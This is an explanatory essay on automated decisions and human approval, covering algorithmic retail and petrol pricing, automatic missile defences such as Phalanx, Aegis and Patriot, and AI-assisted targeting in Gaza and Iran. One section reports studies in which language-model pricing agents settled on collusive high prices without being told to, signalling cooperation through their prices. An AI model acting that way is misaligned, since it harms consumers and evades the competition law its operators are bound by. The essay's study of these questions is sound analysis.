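The two fastest retailers, A and B, reacted to price changes by the slowest, D and E. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13% more often than usual, and B 34% more often. They reacted similarly to E's price changes.

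Since these reactions took up to three days, a person could have approved any one of them without much delay. The difficulty was the number of price changes. Retailer A made about 236 a day on allergy medicines alone, so checking each for a minute would have taken almost four hours. At the same rate, a shop with 10,000 products would need 315 hours of checking every day.

Most of those checks would cost more than they save. If 1% of the changes are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors and each error costs the shop $5, a check saves 3 cents on average, but a one-minute check costs 67 cents at the wage used earlier. The reviewer is the slowest step, and wrong prices cost the shop less than checking every change would, so the second and third conditions hold.

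### Why a fast rival can raise prices

It seems natural that faster pricing should mean fiercer competition. Brown and MacKay argue the opposite, using a model that is simple enough to work through by hand. Two shops have no costs, and each sells

1 − its own price + its rival's price

Each shop then earns the most by charging half of (1 + its rival's price). If both set their prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

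Now suppose that shop 2 has software that responds at once to any price shop 1 sets. Shop 1 does best by charging 1.50, to which shop 2 responds with 1.25. If shop 1 cut its price to 1.125, its profit would fall from 1.125 to about 1.05, because shop 2's software would immediately drop its own price to about 1.06. The cut would raise shop 1's profit, to about 1.27, if shop 2 kept its price at 1.25. Shop 1 knows in advance that shop 2 will respond, so it keeps its price at 1.50.

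| Speed of shop 2 | Price at shop 1 | Price at shop 2 | Profit of shop 1 | Profit of shop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as shop 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Can respond halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Responds at once | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |

The faster shop's automatic response works as a commitment that discourages price cuts, because the slower shop can be sure that any cut will trigger it. In a letter to Britain's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown wrote that slower rivals may "give up" on price competition. They stressed that this is not collusion, since the faster shop has outmanoeuvred its rivals rather than coordinated with them.

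The slower shop earns less than its rival but more than it would if both had the same speed. If both could change prices twice per period, each would earn 1 again, and one of them would gain by paying up to 8% of its profit to become slower. This seriously weakens the simple argument that a slower firm must speed up to survive. The first condition holds only in part, because a firm profits from being faster than its rival but may not profit from catching up with a faster one.

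Retailers face a different choice from the two payment companies in the earlier example, whose customers wanted fast service. Someone buying allergy tablets does not care how often the shop updates its prices. Retailers also get most of their gain from customers, whereas the faster firms in the trading races took money directly from slower ones.

To estimate how much customers lose, Brown and MacKay fitted a larger version of the model to the five retailers and compared the results with a simulated market in which all five set prices at the same time. Unequal speed raised average prices by 5.2% and the retailers' combined profits by 9.6%. Consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, fell by 4.1%. A's profit rose by 22%, while D and E, the slowest, each gained about 4%. If the same held for everything these retailers sell online in personal care, customers would lose roughly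 $300 million a year.

These results come from a simulation that used Google searches to estimate each retailer's market share. The large price gaps in the data also partly reflect differences other than speed. In the simulated market with equal speeds, D and E would still charge 32% and 36% more than A, probably because their customers are less inclined to shop around. Speed explains much more of the price gap between A and B.

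D and E were still updating once a week when the study ended, and they may have survived for reasons unrelated to the model. Four of the five retailers also had many physical shops. A slow retailer can also become faster by buying another company. When Walmart bought the online shop Jet.com in 2016, press reports described Jet.com's pricing technology as a major benefit. The argument that competition selects for faster firms depends on slow firms failing or copying fast ones, and neither happened at these retailers over a year and a half.

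A real case from the petrol trade supports the idea that unequal speed softens competition. An antitrust settlement meant to protect customers slowed down one petrol retailer by ending its access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices, while the others kept theirs. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) found that price competition then weakened. Prices rose and rival firms made more money, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026).

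The effect may be stronger when the faster firm also commits to its pricing rule for a long time. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) model a program that undercuts a slower rival whenever the rival charges less than a target price. The rival raises its price to avoid this, even if it considers only its current profit. In some cases customers are worse off than if the two firms had colluded. The rival does not need to know about the program. A manager who tries small price cuts will find that they bring in few customers, because the program matches each cut, and may conclude that higher prices are better.

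This gives firms a reason to remove people that has little to do with saving time. A manager who must approve every price may lose patience and abandon the strategy, which weakens the threat. Companies that sell pricing software advertise that a shop can "set it and forget it", and one source lists preventing rash decisions as a benefit of the software. These companies also sell speed, with one offering hourly updates in its basic version and responses within 90 seconds in its premium version.

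### When every petrol station has the software

German petrol stations provide evidence on what happens when competitors are equally fast. Pricing software that learns from past sales became widely available there in 2017. The law already required stations to publish their prices, so the software could follow every competitor. Another article called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports the developers' claim that a large majority of users let the software run without human intervention. People can still choose its goal, such as keeping market share, and set limits such as a minimum price.

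Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as a user if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software came on the market.

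Better-managed stations may have been more likely to buy the software, which would bias a simple comparison between stations with and without it. The researchers therefore relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which should not depend on the skill of one local manager. They estimated that the software raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. The effect came from stations with local competitors. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

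In places with two or three petrol stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, though it is much smaller as a percentage of the pump price. The 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues had estimated a 28% rise in margins in places with two stations, or 2.2 cents a litre, which adds €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

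After all the local stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with one of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if it knows the cut will win no customers. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut one another. The study found no direct evidence that any petrol company or software firm had broken the law.

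In Germany, margins did not change when only one of two stations adopted the software, whereas in the study of online retailers, unequal speed raised prices. This may be because the speed difference was smaller in Germany, where a station manager can change a price the same day, which retailers D and E could not do. Brown and MacKay also show that two equally fast programs can keep prices high with very simple rules. If each shop in the example charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price, both charge 1.50 and earn 1.50. This is the most they could earn by colluding, and neither gains by changing its rule.

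The German result also weakens the first condition. Margins rose when competing stations were equally fast, so the increase did not come from being faster than a competitor. But the study measured margins, not sales, and a station that adopted the software alone may have won customers from its slower neighbour.

### Pricing agents built on language models

Older learning programs needed long training before they could keep prices high, and a competitor could exploit them. Language models come already trained. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Fish and colleagues let such models set prices in a simulated market and found that they charged more than competition allows, without instructions to collude.

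Whether pricing software settles on high prices depends heavily on the software it competes against. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two agents built on the same kind of language model readily settled on high prices. When one of them faced an older program that learns by trial and error, cooperation broke down. The language model used its prices to signal cooperation, but the other program could not interpret them. Prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds, and the language model began cutting its prices defensively. The paper suggests that regulators encourage competing firms to use different kinds of software.

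Experiments with two sellers probably overstate the danger in larger markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most studies cover only two sellers, while economic theory and laboratory experiments with people indicate that more sellers make collusion harder. The paper also notes that competition law generally requires an agreement, and that it is unclear who is liable when programs keep prices high and no person intended it.

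Firms that buy the same software from one supplier may be easier to prosecute. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software helps American landlords set rents. They claimed that landlords had used it to coordinate higher rents.

### Limits on price changes

There is no sign that retailers or petrol stations have gone back to having a person approve each price. They have little reason to, because customers pay for the higher margins. A reviewer would not protect those customers, because a reviewer at a petrol station would see a price close to the competitor's that earned the station more money, and would approve it. Prices could even rise if only one firm slowed down to allow for review, according to Brown and MacKay's model.

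Germany instead limits how often stations can raise prices. Since April 2026, they may do so only once a day, at noon, though they can still cut prices at any time. The rule binds all rivals, so the fourth condition no longer fully holds, but it slows the software without bringing a person back into pricing decisions. Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the federal competition authority has recorded many deviations, which the states are now examining.

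The government's first evaluation found that fuel prices have become steadier over the day but probably no lower, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. Stations now change prices only six or seven times a day. *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reports a trade association survey in which just over two thirds of independent stations wanted the noon rule abolished. According to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026), the upper house of parliament was discussing the rule's future by September.

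The rule's design may partly explain the disappointing results. It delays price rises but still lets a program match a competitor's cut immediately, the response Assad and colleagues linked to higher margins. A station that cuts its price must also wait until the next noon to raise it again, which makes cutting riskier.

Brown and MacKay suggest that regulators could forbid pricing software from using competitors' prices as an input, while still letting it respond to demand as often as a shop likes. Regulators could also restrict the automated collection of competitors' prices, which might be easier to enforce. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing software in simulated markets before firms use it, and flag any program that punishes price cuts.

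## Missile defences that fire without waiting for approval

Since about 1980, navies have used weapons that can fire at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot. A law can't delay the missile, as it can delay a petrol station's price rise until noon.

### The time budget

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it then arrives in

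25,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 83 seconds

The crew can spend only part of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm that the object is real and work out its course. The captain wants to destroy the missile before it comes within 5 kilometres of the ship, which happens after 67 seconds, and wants time for a second try if the first interceptor misses. If interceptors fly at 900 metres a second, the second interceptor must launch by the 61-second mark. If the crew needs 5 seconds to see that the first has missed, the first must launch by the 47-second mark. The crew therefore has 37 seconds after the radar has finished to identify the missile and decide to fire.

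A trained person can manage that for one missile, but if four arrive together and one officer handles them in turn, the officer has about nine seconds for each. A missile three times as fast arrives in 28 seconds, and even a crew that gives up the second try has less than seven seconds to decide. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan traces Aegis, the American navy's main air defence system, to the problem of many missiles attacking almost at once. The navy knew that its weapons from the 1950s and 1960s could not handle such attacks.

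Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is designed to destroy missiles that get past other defences. If its shells are effective out to two kilometres, it has under seven seconds to destroy a missile flying at 300 metres a second. In the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, Kunstmann (2025) writes that engineers created such weapons to respond automatically, faster than humans can react.

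### Approving a category of targets in advance

All three of the best-known American systems let their crews choose how much to approve.

| System | A person approves each shot | The machine fires by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Manual mode: the computer recommends firing, and the operator fires | Automatic mode: the computer selects the target and fires, and the operator can override it |
| Aegis | Operators select the weapon, and the computer works out the timing | The computer fires at anything that meets conditions the crew has entered |
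| Patriot | Semi-automatic mode: nothing fires until an operator authorises it | Automatic mode: the system fires unless an operator stops it |

*MK 15*, a U.S. Navy fact sheet on Phalanx, states that in automatic mode the gun also assesses whether it has destroyed the target. Some ships also have a system that links their radars and weapons and covers the whole range. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a navy training text, explains that a crew can use this system for advice or let it fire guns and launch decoys by itself.

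Commanders choose the mode according to the threat they expect, and the people on watch set it. When the US Army introduced its Patriot air and missile defence system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to direct each step.

Before a weapon goes into automatic mode, somebody decides that anything fitting a certain description will be a target for as long as the weapon stays on. That person approves the targets in advance, without seeing the individual cases. An operator who can still stop the weapon is formally on the loop, but is in practice out of it during the last seven seconds of a missile's flight.

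### The Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under freedom of information law, reconstructs the evening almost minute by minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.50 p.m. | The Phalanx operator goes to the toilet without telling the officer in charge |
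| 9.01 | The ship's radar picks up the fighter |
| 9.03 | A sailor asks to send a radio warning, and the officer in charge tells him to wait |
| 9.05 | The fighter turns towards the ship, and nobody notices |
| 9.07 | The fighter launches its first missile, and the officer in charge notices the turn |
| 9.08 | The ship sends its first warning, and the fighter launches its second missile |
| 9.09 | Both missiles hit |

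Phalanx remained in stand-by throughout, and the ship fired nothing. The officers on watch had assumed the fighter would fly past. They also believed the ship was at a lower state of alert than the captain thought.

Even an automatic weapon needs someone to decide to switch it on, and nobody in the crew did. They had eight minutes from radar contact and about two from the first launch, so human reaction time was not the main problem.

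The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that the investigators blamed serious failures of command and thought the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. It is less certain that Phalanx alone would have stopped both missiles. It had been failing one of its tests intermittently because of a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it since March. The ship also never turned to give its weapons a clear field of fire.

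The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the captain and the weapons officer were reprimanded and left the navy. Commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at.

### The Vincennes, 1988

Less than fourteen months later, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and 290 people died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

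People decided to shoot down the airliner despite the evidence on their own screens. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and its data were accurate.

The airliner took off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, and Flight 655 sent a code that civilian aircraft use. But a sailor left his query equipment set to the area of the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away from it. The equipment probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and the sailor announced an F-14. A colleague checked the flight schedule but did not find Flight 655. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*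 attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

Shortly before the captain fired, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his screen would have shown it climbing. The investigators consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The captain's air defence adviser passed on the reports without checking his own console, and the large displays the captain used could not show altitude.

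About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain had known about the aircraft for only the last three minutes and 40 seconds, and he was also directing the fight with the gunboats. He held his fire at 20 miles, then launched two missiles when the airliner was about nine miles away.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. He attributed the mistake largely to stress and lack of time, and mentioned the memory of the *Stark* as a factor. He also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly so close to the fighting. He recommended no disciplinary action, but proposed changes including an option to show altitude on the large displays, query equipment that follows the aircraft, and training amid civilian air traffic.

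An automatic mode might not have saved the airliner. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so the outcome would have depended on the conditions the crew had entered and how they had labelled the aircraft. Human approval failed as a safeguard because the captain had the power to hold fire but lacked accurate information. He also had strong reasons not to wait, since a missed attack could have killed his own crew, a mistaken shot would kill strangers, and the rules written after the *Stark* encouraged him to act early.

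### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes both shootdowns. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

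In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this check failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. A battalion-level officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the officer had unknowingly approved a shot, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

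The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three main shortcomings. The transponder system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Weak data links meant that a battery often had little idea what other units could see. And Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

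The board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the field may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, software that classified 99.9999% of them correctly would still make two mistakes.

Patriot's crews were poorly prepared to catch such mistakes. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow aircraft. Bainbridge described the same decline in plant operators. The army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills". Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992, but the army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

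### Whether people regained control after 2003

After the second incident, the US Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, formally barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily no more Iraqi missiles came. The air force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control, and the army revised the software, added oversight to the chain of command and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

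It is less clear that the crews became better at catching errors. Hawley's 2007 report describes a test of the new software in which friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent". Ten years later he wrote that the army had barely lengthened training, and that it moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

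The army could go back to requiring human permission to fire because Iraq launched few missiles. Waiting did little harm, while mistakes killed the coalition's own pilots, so the third condition no longer held. Against dozens of missiles at once, the same restriction might have caused more deaths than it prevented. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission from the air force.

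### Why automatic defences have lasted

All four conditions hold for a ship facing several missiles on the open sea. A faster response improves its chance of survival, and the person is the slowest step. The captain could lose the ship by waiting and would rarely hit anything friendly by firing. No rule requires every navy to approve each shot. American policy has long required "positive human control" of automated missile defences, but Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term and that in practice it may mean little more than having someone at the console. The wider rules on autonomous weapons have not stopped navies from letting these systems fire without approval.

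Navies have been able to accept this arrangement for decades because they usually keep it within narrow limits. Phalanx is a defensive system with the single task of destroying things that threaten the ship, and its short range means it cannot seek out distant targets. Crews can switch it on when they expect an attack and off afterwards. Its main targets are also easy to recognise, since few harmless objects fly fast and low straight at a warship. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, one source said that a crew could set the system to look only for something moving at the speed of a rocket.

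The navy has kept people involved where targets are harder to recognise. The newer version of Phalanx can engage anti-ship missiles automatically, but a person stays in the loop when it engages small boats and helicopters.

Patriot exceeded two of these limits in 2003. Its task was still narrow and defensive, but targets were not easy to identify in a sky full of friendly aircraft, and crews kept watch for weeks. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, but was used at lower altitudes. Hawley considers the mode reasonable for Safeguard, because its mission was to fight the opening of a nuclear war.

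### Drones and the cost of hesitating

Small drones strain the same two limits. On radar, a small drone can resemble a bird, a hobbyist's aircraft or one of the defender's own drones. A military base may face drones at any hour for months, so its defences can never be off for long. A base in its own country may also be near an airport or a town.

Drones are slow, however. One that flies at 30 metres a second and comes into view at two kilometres takes 67 seconds to arrive, nearly as long as the sea-skimming missile does. But drones are cheap enough to send in large numbers, and if ten arrive together, a single operator has less than seven seconds for each.

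The Pentagon has responded by discouraging officials from hesitating. It set up a task force in 2025 to coordinate counter-drone work. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth also wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

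These instructions concern how quickly people grant permission to fire, and people still make that decision. But the instructions affect the third condition, because an official who refuses or delays now has to put that on record. This gives officials a personal reason to approve quickly, which could make their approval a formality. A base that needs to handle more drones can instead add operators, or let one person approve fire against a whole group of drones after checking that no friendly aircraft are among them.

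## AI-assisted choice of bombing targets in Gaza and Iran

An army choosing which buildings or people to bomb often has hours or days to decide, unlike a ship's crew, which may have only seconds to stop a missile. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used software that proposes targets much faster than people can examine them. Both governments say people still make the decisions, but those people reportedly spend less time on each target than before, in some cases less than half a minute.

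### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation into Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*). According to the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and the army's list of suspects for assassination at one point contained about 37,000 Gazans.

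An officer had to approve each name before a bombing. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. One source called the human staff a "rubber stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one officer in an eight-hour shift without breaks could clear

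8 × 3,600 ÷ 20 = 1,440 names

The reported error rate was about 10%, so the software would have wrongly marked around 144 of those people. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman on the list but not a man whom the software had confused with a militant, so even a conscientious officer would miss most errors.

The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says the software's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. It also described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous intelligence officers, so outsiders cannot easily verify the 20-second figure. Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can require independent examination while officers working through a long list approve names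 with little scrutiny.

The army seems to have used AI to produce more targets. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* describes the aim as removing the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence. +972 had earlier reported on Habsora, a system that proposes buildings to bomb. The Conversation adds that a third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families.

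### How Maven turns data into targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that helps commanders plan strikes. It takes in data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and identifies objects or places that might be targets. Staff can then move a possible target into a queue for military leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving items between them by hand (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

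Anthropic's language model Claude helps sift the data. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. A commander still has to approve a strike.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that strikes in the Iran war hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Maven supported almost all American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Just Security describes the first day's total as ten times what the military could process before Maven. If the number of reviewers had stayed the same, each target would have received a tenth of the attention.

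General Michael Kurilla, who helped build Maven before he retired, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that a shortage of analysed data had once limited the pace of American strikes in Afghanistan. Lyngaas writes that having more data then required more people to review and approve targets. Maven sped up the earlier steps, which likely made human review the bottleneck, consistent with Amdahl's law.

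### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182. Most of the dead were children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

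The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the details come mainly from officials who spoke to journalists. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation for a newsletter strongly critical of the Trump administration. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base, and by 2018 they showed a playground at the school. Several later chances to correct the error were reportedly missed.

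| Chance to correct the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 | The analyst recorded them in a system that did not feed the main intelligence database |
| Civilian-harm specialists could have reviewed the site | None did, after the regional command had cut its team from ten people to one |
| The targeting platform carried warnings to recheck old intelligence | Officials ignored them for "expediency" |
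| Maven could have flagged the outdated file | Some staff expected it to, but it did not |

The row on ignored warnings comes from three CNN sources cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). That row is hard to reconcile with the last one. If officials dismissed a warning that software displayed, they chose speed over a check, whereas if Maven displayed no warning, they showed automation bias by trusting it to do a job it wasn't doing. The two accounts may also concern different parts of the system or different warnings.

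AI's share of the blame is also in dispute. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the inquiry named overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside old intelligence and staff cuts. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

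If Petraeus is right, the approval step existed but failed. More time alone would not have been enough, because the database entry would still have shown the commander a military base. The commander needed a recent photograph of the site and someone with time to look at it. Erfan writes that Maven had cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. If the one remaining civilian-harm specialist at the regional command had reviewed 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, they would have had 29 seconds for each.

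### Repairs to the software

After the strike, the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike.

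Like the limits that stock exchanges and brokers added after the Flash Crash, these automatic checks run too quickly to slow the campaign. But Maven has to infer what people are doing inside a building, which is harder to do reliably than comparing a stock order with a number. It also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If nobody updates the entry for a school, the next list may contain the same error, and the safeguard will depend on the software flagging it and a person taking the warning seriously.

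Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that introducing Project Maven, the programme that grew into the current system, had this effect. A rise in deaths does not prove that the software was responsible, since the kind of fighting also affects the toll. Even a more accurate system can kill more civilians in total if it allows many more strikes. If errors per strike halved while strikes increased tenfold, there would be five times as many errors.

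### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported in September 2026 that this was false. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says an analyst had used AI to prepare the intelligence report and had misidentified the cargo. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom thought the episode had almost started a war.

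Somebody discovered the mistake when military aircraft were already in the air. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN did not explain how the mistake was discovered or exactly how the analyst had used AI. A commander may have asked for better evidence, or another agency may have happened to know what the ship was carrying, so the episode can't be counted as a success for the approval step.

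Whoever found the error had time because intercepting a ship is slow. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, and unless it is about to reach port, a warship can follow it while analysts check the report. The United States also had a strong reason to get the answer right, since boarding the ship by mistake risked conflict with China.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources or tell colleagues how uncertain they were. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from. A commander further up the chain may then receive a polished report and have no obvious reason to doubt it.

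### Moving targets and long lists

Military leaders often justify AI targeting with Boyd's idea of acting faster than the enemy. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said AI tools helped leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Speed clearly matters for some targets. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in the open for ten minutes. If detecting it takes two minutes and a weapon takes five to reach it, the commander has three minutes to decide, and the launcher would escape during a 20-minute review.

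Naval bases and schools do not move, so analysts could have rechecked the site in Minab at any time in the seven years after their colleague noticed the changes. Approving such targets faster lets an army strike more of them, but it does not help the army react before the enemy does.

The army could have investigated each name on Lavender's list carefully in advance, since whether someone belongs to Hamas does not usually change within hours. It needed to act quickly only after locating a person, because people move around and an army that wants to bomb someone at home may have only a few hours. At an hour per name, 100 officers working eight-hour days could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 46 days. The army spent twenty seconds per name because of its own choices about staff and the number of targets, not because an enemy forced it to.

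An opening attack is a harder case because the defender will hide whatever survives the first hours, so hitting 1,000 targets in a day may achieve more than hitting them over a month. But the attacker decides when to begin and can check the target list first. Washington set the deadline, and according to Erfan's summary, staff had little time because the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February.

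The military benefit of striking more targets is also uncertain. Cooper reportedly told the White House in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war might have gone no better with fewer strikes, but it gives little reason to think that more strikes would win it.

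The first condition therefore held for mobile targets but only weakly for the rest, where the gain came from the number of targets. Human review was probably the slowest step once software was filling the target lists, although armies could have added reviewers. The third condition largely held, since civilians in Gaza and Iran bore most of the harm from mistakes, while a commander who slowed the campaign would have had to answer for it. As for the fourth, the law of armed conflict binds every army and makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties as far as feasible, but Lyngaas notes that it sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in choosing targets.

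Even so, neither army openly abandoned human approval. Shortening it gave them most of the speed they would have gained by removing it. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name instead of an hour can clear 180 times as many, and a person is still formally responsible for each decision.

### The targeting doctrine of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing and attacking targets, but did not publish it. Bloomberg revealed the changes on 25 June after seeing internal documents. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes the doctrine's central phrase, which describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under the existing approach, a person initiates each action.

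If AI initiates actions, the human would be on the loop. How much this matters depends on what counts as an action. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) describes AI starting certain steps of the targeting process under supervision, which could mean sending a drone to look again at a building. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders control each use of force.

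The stated reasons for the change include increasing the tempo of operations and competition. According to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report on Bloomberg's findings, the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI might require the American military to use fully autonomous systems. The Joint Staff attributed the revision to several years of study and lessons from past operations.

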